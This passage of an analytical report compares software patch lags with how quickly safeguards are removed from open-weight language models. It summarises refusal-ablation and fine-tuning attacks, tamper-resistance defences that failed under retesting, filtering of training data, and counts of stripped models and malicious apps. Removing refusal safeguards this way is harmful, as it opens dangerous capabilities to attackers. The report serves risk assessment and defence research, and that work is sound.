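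In about 46 of the 52 cases (88%), the average organisation patched the flaw after attacks had begun. In 29 of the 52, attacks began on or before the day of disclosure, so even fast patching after disclosure would have been too late. Patching in time was possible for the other 23, but the average organisation was too slow on about 17 of them. Qualys chose the 52 cases because it had complete timelines for them, so well-known flaws are probably overrepresented.

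### Software that updates itself

On a company server, somebody has to approve the patch, test it and schedule downtime, whereas a browser can download and install its own update automatically. The *Chrome Security Update FAQ*, from Google's Chromium project, explains that quick installation matters because once a fix is out, attackers find it easier and cheaper to exploit the flaw in copies that don't have it.

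The clearest measurement is an old one, from a study that Frei (2009) announced in *New Browser Security Paper*. Frei and Thomas Duebendorfer of Google used Google's web server logs to see which browser versions people were running. Twenty-one days after a new release, 97% of Chrome users had it, compared with 85% of Firefox users. The figures for Safari and Opera were 53% and 24%, according to SC Media's *Chrome most updated browser*. The study attributed Chrome's lead to silent updates, which users could not turn off.

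After three weeks, 3% of Chrome users still had to update, while after four weeks the organisations in Qualys's data still had 35% of instances to patch. The comparison is rough. The browser study counted only copies in use and only minor updates within the same major version, which leaves out people stuck on a much older browser. On the other hand, it measured time from the update's release, whereas Qualys measures from the listing, by which time a patch has often been available for a while. A difference this large probably reflects a real advantage for automatic updates.

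Records from inside companies show the same pattern. In Qualys's data on 52 flaws, the median time to patch laptops and similar devices was consistently under 14 days, even for flaws with more than 12 million instances. The median was 125 days for the WebLogic flaw and 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's network equipment. Companies already have automated patching for laptops, but they often update network equipment by hand during scheduled downtime.

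Laptops are so numerous that they dominate any curve that counts instances. This may be why patching looks worse in Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Tenable, a competitor of Qualys that also supplied data to Verizon, grouped listed flaws by product type and found that for nearly every type, more than half of the affected machines were unpatched. This grouping shows products such as development tools and remote-management software separately, even if few machines run them.

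Automatic updating doesn't reach everyone. Security Magazine reported in 2020 that 83% of the security firm Menlo's business customers running Chrome 86, then the latest major version, had a build with known flaws, although a fix may have been available for more than six days. *Who's left behind*, a 2020 study of some 35,000 applications, used three years of logs from a large content-delivery network, which serves web pages and downloads for other companies. On some platforms, up to 25% of requests came from application versions more than 100 days out of date, and 16% from versions more than 300 days behind. Some people choose not to update, and others have phones too old to get support.

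### Exposure

The exposure formula combines the speed of attackers with the speed of patching:

E(t) = A(t) × (1 − C(t))

Exposure is A × (1 − C), where A is the chance that an exploit is in use and C is the patched share. For a flaw already under attack, A is 1. At day 28 in 2025, C was 0.65, so exposure was 0.35. In 2024 it would have been 0.27. With 97% of copies updated, as in the Chrome study, it would be 0.03.

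For most flaws A is close to zero. If it is 0.01, exposure cannot exceed 0.01 even if no one installs the patch.

An exposure of 0.35 does not mean that 35% of systems will be broken into, because A records only whether attackers are using an exploit, not how many attackers there are or whom they choose. The formula also gives a firewall that faces the internet the same weight as a laptop behind it, though organisations do seem to treat the two differently. In 2024 they fully fixed about 54% of the exploited flaws in VPNs and other internet-facing devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*, compared with 38% of listed flaws in general. But firewalls are also easier to finish patching, because a company has fewer of them than laptops.

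Some unpatched systems are safer than the formula implies, for example because the company has cut them off from the network or blocked the traffic that an attack needs. A patch also does not remove an attacker who got in before it was installed, so some patched systems are less safe than the formula implies. A company with a high C can still be at risk, since one vulnerable machine may be enough to let an attacker in.

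Exposure on a single date is also a poor measure of how long systems stayed vulnerable. Qualys measures exposure in machine-days, the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days each stayed vulnerable. For Follina, a flaw that let attackers take over Windows computers through a Word document, the average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated roughly 33,000 machine-days. About 36% of that came in the month before disclosure, when attackers were already using the flaw, and 44% came after day 23, when the organisation had already patched more than half of its machines.

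Attackers become less likely to return to a flaw the longer it goes without an attack. Using six years of observations of about 1,000 flaws, Verizon found that the chance of a new attack within 30 days dropped by roughly half once a flaw had gone 30 days without one, by half again at 90 days, and again at around nine months.

However, of 991 listed flaws with attacks in the 12 months to February 2026, nearly half were under attack almost constantly, on an average of 96% of days. Four-fifths of those had CVEs from before 2024. For flaws like these, A stays near 1 for years, and exposure falls only because C rises. Raising C requires changing the vulnerable copies, which a developer cannot do for model weights that people have already downloaded. Even in software, C never quite reaches 1. Qualys attributes the remaining unpatched machines to old systems that are hard to change, critical systems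 that companies are reluctant to interrupt, and uncertainty about who is responsible for the patch.

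## Experiments on removing and hardening safeguards

Researchers have removed safeguards from open-weight models in the laboratory many times, often with fewer than a hundred examples and, for small models, probably a few minutes of training. When other researchers tested methods for making refusal training harder to remove, they found that the methods added little time. Filtering hazardous text out of the training data has held up better, though its main test lasted only about 17 hours.

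### What removal costs

In a typical experiment, researchers give a model a list of harmful requests, alter its weights, and then repeat the requests. They often test the model on ordinary questions too, because a model that complies with every request but gives wrong answers is much less dangerous.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave the model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate its answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share with the most harmful rating rose from 0.3% before fine-tuning to 50.0% after. With 50 examples it reached 80.3%, and using 100 made no further difference. The ten-example run took five training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

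The change was larger in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Fine-tuning it on ten examples cost under $0.20 and raised the same share from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, also weakened the safeguards. In one such test the share for Llama-2-7b-Chat rose to 16.1%, so people who adapt an open-weight model for a harmless purpose may accidentally weaken its refusal training.

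Soon afterwards, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for under $200. Their method trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which keeps the cost low even for a large model.

Refusal ablation needs no training run. A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers that can be strong, weak or absent. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found one direction in each chat model they studied that largely controlled refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Suppressing the direction made them comply with many of those requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

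Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, applied both methods to Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The Llama models ranged from one billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of them originally complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons. After refusal ablation or fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, compliance was as high as 95%.

In the same study, Dombrowski and colleagues gave the models a multiple-choice test of biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and stripping the safeguards hardly changed it. They multiply accuracy by compliance to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities", and call the increase in this product after stripping the safety gap. If compliance rose to 95% for both models, the product would be 0.52 for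 the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. Before stripping, it was below 0.05 for most models, regardless of size, so a developer who tests only the version it releases will not see that the danger grows with model size.

The product is a crude measure. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always complied would score 0.25, so part of the small model's 0.52 is guesswork. The knowledge questions are also easier to publish safely than a test of real weapons planning, but a model could do well on them and still plan badly. The growing gap appeared in both model families, though two is a small sample.

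Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage. When Dombrowski and colleagues had another model rate answers to harmless trivia questions, fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Models altered by refusal ablation, which used less computing than fine-tuning, scored almost as well as the originals.

In a larger comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models of up to eight billion parameters. It scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an altered model only if its score on a general knowledge test had fallen by no more than a tenth. For every model, at least one method produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. The limit on lost ability mattered because, without it, the settings that gave one model, Qwen3-8B, its highest harmfulness score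 also cut its accuracy on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

In their early tests of bigger models, size gave no protection. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 after the same kind of fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for its eight-billion-parameter relative. OpenAI also trained a copy of gpt-oss, its open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, to comply with unsafe requests before releasing the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy's refusal rate fell to nearly 0% and that it kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

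### Why refusal training comes off easily

A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Refusal training comes later and is much smaller. It changes how the model responds to harmful requests, but most of the knowledge needed to answer them remains in the weights.

The ten-example experiment is good evidence that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed to answer harmful requests. Ten examples can't teach a model much chemistry or programming, yet the fine-tuned model answered harmful requests in 11 categories that it had never seen in fine-tuning. The knowledge scores in the Safety Gap experiments also support this, since they would have risen if removing safeguards had added knowledge and fallen if refusal training were hard to remove without losing knowledge.

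*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who wrote that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities. Removing such a wrapper takes far less work than rebuilding the abilities under it.

Studies of models' internals are consistent with these results but suggest that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is unclear, and finds a different direction for each. The directions share a common core, and some refusal components remain after ablation. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model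 can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. These findings matter for designing better safeguards but have less bearing on how quickly safeguards can be removed, because suppressing one direction already removes most refusals.

Developers have also tried "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge and should be harder to reverse than training it to refuse. But *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, cites several studies that reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Such a small set could hardly have retaught the model a whole subject, so unlearning had probably hidden much of the knowledge rather than deleting it.

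### From training steps to hours

Papers on removing safeguards usually measure the effort in examples, training steps or dollars, but O'Brien and colleagues also report the time. Their longest attacks, on models with 6.9 billion parameters, ran for up to 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, a type of processor common in AI data centres, or roughly six seconds a step.

At the same rate, the five steps that Qi and colleagues needed in 2023 to remove half the refusals from a model of similar size would take about 30 seconds. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because the hardware and the length of the examples differed, but it would still be minutes at most. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the computing cost of the 17-hour run at about $200. That is close to the spending limit that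 Lermen and colleagues reported for their 70-billion-parameter model. At this price, their limit would buy about 34 processor-hours, or just over four hours on eight processors.

These times cover only the training. Before it, someone has to rent hardware, collect examples and get the software to work with a model that may have a new design. Afterwards, they have to check that the altered model still answers well. Failed runs also take time. Hossain and colleagues made 40 attempts for each combination of model and method and kept the most harmful result that passed the ability test.

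Removing safeguards also takes longer with very large models. Dombrowski and colleagues' software could not strip them from the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on their eight high-end processors, so they wrote separate code to fine-tune a compressed version. They could not apply refusal ablation to that version.

The time it takes to remove safeguards in a laboratory is therefore a lower bound on the time from a model's release to the first copy without safeguards, as long as the person making that copy uses a similar method and similar hardware. A better method could be faster. AI agents could also shorten the preparation, since developers are training them to do engineering tasks like fine-tuning a model. The bound applies only to the first person to remove the safeguards, because once that person posts the copy, everyone else only has to download it.

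### Training models to resist tampering

Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In *Representation Noising* (2024), Domenic Rosati and colleagues trained a model so that its activations on harmful questions became close to random noise, which should leave little that an attacker could use to restore harmful answers. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

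Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They first scramble the way the model processes hazardous subjects, then simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that those attacks fail. They claimed that TAR resisted 28 test attacks, some of which ran for 5,000 steps. At six seconds a step, 5,000 steps would take about eight hours, a large increase from 30 seconds.

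Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the models that the two groups had released and found that neither claim held up. For Representation Noising, they kept the original code, examples and settings, changed only the order of the examples, and ran the attack five times. Such random variation alone could make either defence fail. Running the same attack with different software, or slightly rewording the test questions, could also change the result drastically.

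Rosati and colleagues had seen the problem themselves. They report in their appendix that the defence held through three passes over the harmful examples from one random starting point, but failed during the first pass from another at the same setting. They also report a stronger attack that defeated the method.

Random variation between runs favours the attacker, who can keep trying and needs only one success. If an attack works in one run out of five, ten independent runs give an 89% chance of at least one success. A defence that looks strong on average may therefore delay an attacker only by the time a few more runs take, and an attacker with enough hardware can do those runs in parallel.

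Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and others that found the same gap across the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers tested the defences, the best withstood several hundred. Three hundred steps would take about half an hour at the rate above.

The 2026 results are not much better. Hossain and colleagues tested a released TAR model, whose worst harmfulness score after tampering was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's. But even before tampering, its accuracy on the general knowledge test was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary model, and few people would choose to use a model that scores so low. About eight points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The comparison is a little unfair, because TAR's designers mainly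 meant it to restrict knowledge about weapons and claimed only a marginal benefit for refusals.

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven published defences on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. Some helped against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and mostly harmless examples. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it. Such hardening may be useful against accidental removal of safeguards, or for a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and can limit what customers do. The same defences left the score at 0.82 or higher against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals.

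Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper suggests a better way to state such claims, based on the ratings given to safes. A safe rated "TL-15" can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, and does not imply that the safe can't be opened. With a comparable rating for a model, a developer could state how many hours a safeguard would delay an attacker with a given budget.

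*TamperTest*, another recent benchmark, comes closer to this by measuring safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. This produces a curve, somewhat like a patch adoption curve, that shows how quickly a safeguard weakens. Even a good curve would cover only fine-tuning, however. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often get round its safeguards by manipulating prompts or activations, which takes far fewer resources than training.

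### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusal training is weak because the knowledge stays in the weights, a developer could try to leave that knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a list of key terms to flag suspect documents, and in one version they then used a small AI model to select which flagged documents to remove. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

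The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology, in which a model could not compare the possible answers.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival defence that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

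The table converts these results into time, assuming six seconds per step. The times are for models with about seven or eight billion parameters, and only the last one was measured.

| Safeguard | Steps | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training in Llama-2-7b-Chat | 5, for half of harmful requests | 30 seconds |
| Best earlier hardening, tested by others | Several hundred | Half an hour for 300 |
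| TAR, as first claimed | 5,000 | 8 hours |
| Filtered pre-training data | Up to 10,000, still resisting | 17 hours |

The first row measures refusals, while the last measures knowledge. An attacker who strips a filtered model's refusals in a minute gets a model that complies but lacks the knowledge to answer. A developer with no control over users would want a safeguard that works this way.

Filtering training data gave less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The company reused earlier filters for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They trained both models to comply with requests, and the two then did about equally well on biology tests, so halving the data seems to have had little effect.

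The two results are compatible. A fact that appears in 50 documents will still appear in about 25 after a developer drops half of them, and that may be enough for a large model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed nearly everything their filter could find on the subject. They also trained much smaller models on far less text than a leading developer would use, so nobody yet knows how well thorough filtering would work in a model like gpt-oss.

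### Ways around filtering, and its price

A filtered model can use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and, with each one, gave the models a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. An attacker could supply such passages by connecting the model to a search tool or a folder of papers.

The filtered models can still use information in passages supplied to them. A person who can find the right paper can also read it, which limits this gap, but the model still helps if it explains the paper, combines it with others or finds mistakes in a plan. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

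Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against harms that require precise knowledge. Detailed facts about a pathogen appear in few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do it from almost any large collection of text.

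Hacking probably falls in between. Some of it depends on specialist facts, but much of it is programming, which developers want their models to do well. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues gives this as an example of a conflict between safety and usefulness.

It is hard to judge from the published experiments how much filtering harms legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of performance on general tests, but they warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Their filters matched words as well as meaning, so they must have removed some ordinary biology text. A more accurate filter would reduce this loss, and the researchers think building one is a manageable engineering problem.

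### What a well-funded attacker could add

An attacker with more money could remove a model's safeguards and also train it to be better at causing harm. OpenAI tested how far this could go with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had a computing budget of at least $1 million and good technical skills, and who could collect specialist examples but could not build a comparable model from scratch. At the forum post's price, $1 million would buy about 170,000 processor-hours, enough to run 1,000 processors for about a week.

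Researchers trained a released model to stop refusing requests, gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology. The released model had scored zero on one set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The altered model scored above the human expert baseline. Part of this gain came from removing refusals and part from the added training. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

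The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level contest problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and without hints the model solved none of the exercises that simulated attacks on a whole network. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Its main weaknesses were general, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches.

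On most of OpenAI's own tests, the altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both fields. On biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from models already public, and released it in August 2025.

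This may not have been the worst case, because OpenAI was testing its own product, had few specialist examples, and used simple tools compared with what an attacker might build. On the other hand, it didn't give the rival open-weight models the same training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous in comparison than it was. The bigger limitation is the test's age, since a failure to turn the gpt-oss of 2025 into a good hacker is weak evidence about the more capable open-weight models released since. Wallace and colleagues also point out that several releases could each add little risk but together add a great deal.

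The experiment separates the delay in removing a model's refusals from the delay in adding new abilities. Removing refusals takes little time and money, and gives an attacker access to whatever the model already knows. Adding abilities takes specialist data and much more computing, and in this experiment it produced modest results. The main risk for a developer is therefore what a model can already do when it is released.

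### Whether cost can keep attackers out

O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a high barrier. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more, and the added cost is small.

In the forum post's scenario, a safeguard has to keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years. If computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.4 each year, removing the safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 today. If better training methods are counted as well, the yearly factor is about 4.2 and the required cost is over $700,000. A removal cost of $200 is far too low in either case.

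The lower figure is probably more relevant. Better training methods make it cheaper to build a new model of a given ability, but not necessarily to fine-tune an old one, whose size is fixed. They do reduce the maximum protection any safeguard can provide, since nobody will spend more on restoring a model's knowledge than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch.

Larger models might be harder to retrain. The post assumes that the cost of breaking a safeguard follows

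C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

where N is the model's size and C₀ is the cost at a known size N₀. With $200 at seven billion parameters, reaching $27,000 at 70 billion would need a k of about 2.1, so the cost would have to grow faster than the square of the size. At 700 billion parameters a k of just under 1.1 would be enough, meaning that cost has to grow only slightly faster than size.

According to the post, nobody has published a measurement of k for filtered models. Each training step takes more compute in a larger model, which pushes k up, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, which pushes it down. Early results from Hossain and colleagues give little reason to think that size alone makes refusals more durable, since removing refusals from models with 32 and 70 billion parameters was about as easy as removing them from small ones. They didn't test whether size makes missing knowledge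 harder to restore.

All these calculations leave out the cost of the examples, which may be a larger obstacle than the cost of computing. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection of about 24,000 documents. Its creators reported that making their datasets and tests had cost over $200,000, roughly a thousand times the computing cost of the attack. They also chose fairly harmless material. Collecting dangerous material would take rarer expertise, and an attacker who already had that expertise would have less need of the model. These obstacles last only until someone shares the collection or a retrained model, because other attackers then no longer need to collect the examples themselves.

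## How soon stripped copies appear after a release

For popular open-weight models released in 2026, the earliest reported stripped versions appeared between 90 minutes and about six days after release. These cases show how fast removal can be, but they are weaker evidence of how fast it usually is, because most of the reports come from people with a reason to advertise speed. Two studies have counted thousands of stripped models, but neither reports how long each one took to appear.

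### Reported times for named models

| Model (developer) | Weights published | Earliest reported stripped version | Lag | Parameters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 2026 | Same day | 90 minutes | Not given | The remover's own claim |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 14 August 2026 | 15 August, free download | 9 to 33 hours | 28 billion | Blog of a firm that sells AI audits |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 25 August 2026 | 31 August, paid service | 6 days | Not given; GLM-5.2 had 744 billion | Press reports of a public launch |
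| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | Perhaps 17 October 2026 | 23 October, paid service | Perhaps 6 days | Not given | Seller's announcement; release date guessed from the model's name |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | Undated | Unknown | 1 trillion | A hobbyist's passing remark |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Due 27 July 2026 | No dated report | Unknown | Not given | Official and press reports, for the release date only |

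A programmer who wrote a popular tool for stripping models told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' republication of the investigation. The claim is plausible, since the laboratory work on small models suggests that the computing takes minutes. But the article doesn't say when he posted the altered model, or whether anyone else checked the time.

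The Qwen dates are more precise. EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026) puts the release at 15:00 UTC on a Friday and the first stripped build on the Saturday, which means a gap of 9 to 33 hours. A version packaged for home computers followed on Sunday, and by Monday people had downloaded the first build 4,285 times. EnGenious sells audits of AI systems, and its post elsewhere puts the gap at two days, so the hosting site's upload times would be a better source.

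Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3 six days after the model's weights were released. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release to 25 August, and Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* dates the launch to the following Monday. The startup sells access to the altered model but doesn't offer its weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The six days are therefore the time to a commercial product. The stripping itself must have taken less time, and someone else may have posted a free copy sooner.

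GLM-5.3 is also the best evidence that large models can lose their safeguards quickly. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had 744 billion parameters, according to PulseAugur's *Z.ai releases open-weight GLM-5.2 coding model amid government clampdown*. If GLM-5.3 is close to that size, a small company needed less than a week to remove the safeguards from a model more than twenty times as large as the Qwen model.

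The same startup began selling a stripped DeepSeek model on 23 October, according to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026). The startup gave the original model's name as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. If "1017" means it was released on 17 October, the lag was again six days, but DeepSeek may have labelled the version before publishing its weights, which would make the lag shorter.

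It is harder to tell how soon stripped copies of Moonshot's Kimi models appeared. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, says Kimi K2 was released in July 2025. The only evidence of a stripped K2 in these reports is a remark in a hobbyist's notes that gives no date.

Kimi K3 became available as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 27 July, TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026) still described the release as planned for that day. As with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the date of a stripped copy hardly matters for hacking, because the model's safeguards didn't block exploit development or offensive hacking when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, according to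 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A model's safeguards can be removed well before a stripped copy becomes public. Wallace and colleagues stripped a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release, and the company kept that copy private. The lag for gpt-oss is therefore negative if measured to the first removal, but if measured to the first public posting, it is the time an outsider took to post a stripped copy.

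### Posting a copy and showing that it works

Anyone can upload a model and call it uncensored, whether or not it answers harmful requests or still answers ordinary ones well. The first posting may therefore come before the first usable copy.

The person who uploaded the stripped Qwen model published test results with it. With the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off, its refusal rate on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, fell from 99.0% to 0.0%. Across seven such sets, refusal rates fell from 64–99% to 0–6%. Scores for general ability changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. These results are believable because they are similar to laboratory results for refusal ablation, but they are self-reported.

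A stripped version of GLM-5.3 was on sale within six days of the weights' release. On 3 September, nine days after the release, TechCrunch reported that Abliteration's AI had agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Wright, who cites this test, doesn't say which of the company's models TechCrunch used, but it was probably the stripped GLM-5.3. In late September, about a month after the release, Anthropic described making its own stripped version, which refused none of the ethically dubious requests in a series of tests.

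Even these tests mostly measure whether the model complies with requests, and a short press test doesn't show whether its advice is any good. The startup says the original model's reasoning and coding ability carry over unchanged. That is probably close to true, since refusal ablation reduced performance very little in the laboratory, but the startup has a commercial interest in saying so.

A stripped model may still refuse some requests. A spokesperson for the startup told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm.

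### The ten-minute test

The Financial Times also used the stripping tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to answer. The newspaper and the AI safety group Alice tested a stripped version of Google's Gemma 3, which complied with requests about a chemical attack, card theft and child abuse.

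The ten minutes is the time spent doing the work. Llama 3.3 had been public for over a year, so the test does not show how soon after release someone first stripped it. The test is useful because journalists did the work. An automated tool does most of the preparation that the laboratory times leave out, at least for a model whose design it supports.

The newspaper showed that a beginner can quickly get a model that answers some forbidden questions. Its article reports no refusal rate for the altered Llama model and no test of its general ability, so it doesn't show whether the model was as good as one made by someone experienced at removing safeguards. Hossain and colleagues found that stripping can also damage a model's accuracy.

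### Counting the copies

The fullest count of stripped models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The firm searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 43 terms that strongly suggest a stripped model and 12 that do so only in context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. It also checked everything published by 15 prolific accounts. Together, these searches produced 17,727 candidates.

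GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted the candidates. It rejected 30% as false positives and put the rest into four groups:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| Blends of a stripped model with others | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |

An "original" here is a model whose publisher removed its safeguards. A compressed copy is someone else's repackaged version of that model, usually with its numbers stored less precisely so that it fits on an ordinary computer.

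Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but the number varied widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine each. Without that account, the average falls to about 1.9. Many originals presumably have no copies.

The people who strip models are mostly different from those who repackage them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that published original stripped models and at least 1,011 that published compressed copies, and only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published compressed copies. Of the accounts that published originals, 61% published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, and three accounts published 52% of the copies. The largest, with 2,905 copies, takes requests from the public and has automated part of the work.

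This division of labour creates two lags. The first is between the release and a stripped original, which may need expensive hardware to run. The second is between that original and a version that can run on a laptop, which took about a day for Qwen3.8-27B. 10a Labs publishes no figures for either lag, but an account with a semi-automated process and a public request list has little reason to be slow when a model is popular.

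### What the automated tool changed

According to 10a Labs, removing safeguards before November 2025 required a working knowledge of how a model processes text internally. Then a programmer published the tool that the Financial Times later used, which automates the removal. People published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

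The tool accounts for much of the increase. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. Its share in early 2026 was 54%. The number of accounts that had ever published an original grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About 49% of accounts that used the tool published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those that used fine-tuning. One account stripped models from 72 families in 79 days.

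But the tool may not explain the whole increase. If it accounted for 54% of the 338 models a month, about 155 a month remain, which is still 75% more than the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may also have been made with the tool, because 21% of all the originals carry no sign of the method used and another 17% are recorded only as some kind of refusal ablation. The earlier average also covers nearly two years, so the monthly rate could already have been higher than 89 by the autumn of 2025. Monthly counts for each method would help to separate these explanations.

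The programmer told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with his tool and downloaded them 13 million times. 10a Labs' percentages imply that only about 800 original models had been made with it by early March. Both counts could be right, because the newspaper's article is later and the programmer may have included repackaged copies.

A rise in the monthly total of stripped copies doesn't necessarily mean shorter lags, because the total counts copies of old and new models alike. There are still good reasons to expect the first copy of a model to appear sooner. The tool cuts the time each person needs, and when more people can do the work, the fastest of them is likely to be quicker. A new kind of model may be an exception if everyone has to wait for the tool to support it.

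### Applications built on stripped models

10a Labs also searched GitHub for programs that use stripped models. Of 44,705 candidates, it kept 1,643 that include such a model, recommend one or use one by default. It classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or otherwise exploiting the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest category, at 37%, followed by security tools and document-processing programs, at 16% each.

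The 25% figure is based on what the programs appear to be for, not on whether anyone has used them to cause harm. Many GitHub projects have few users.

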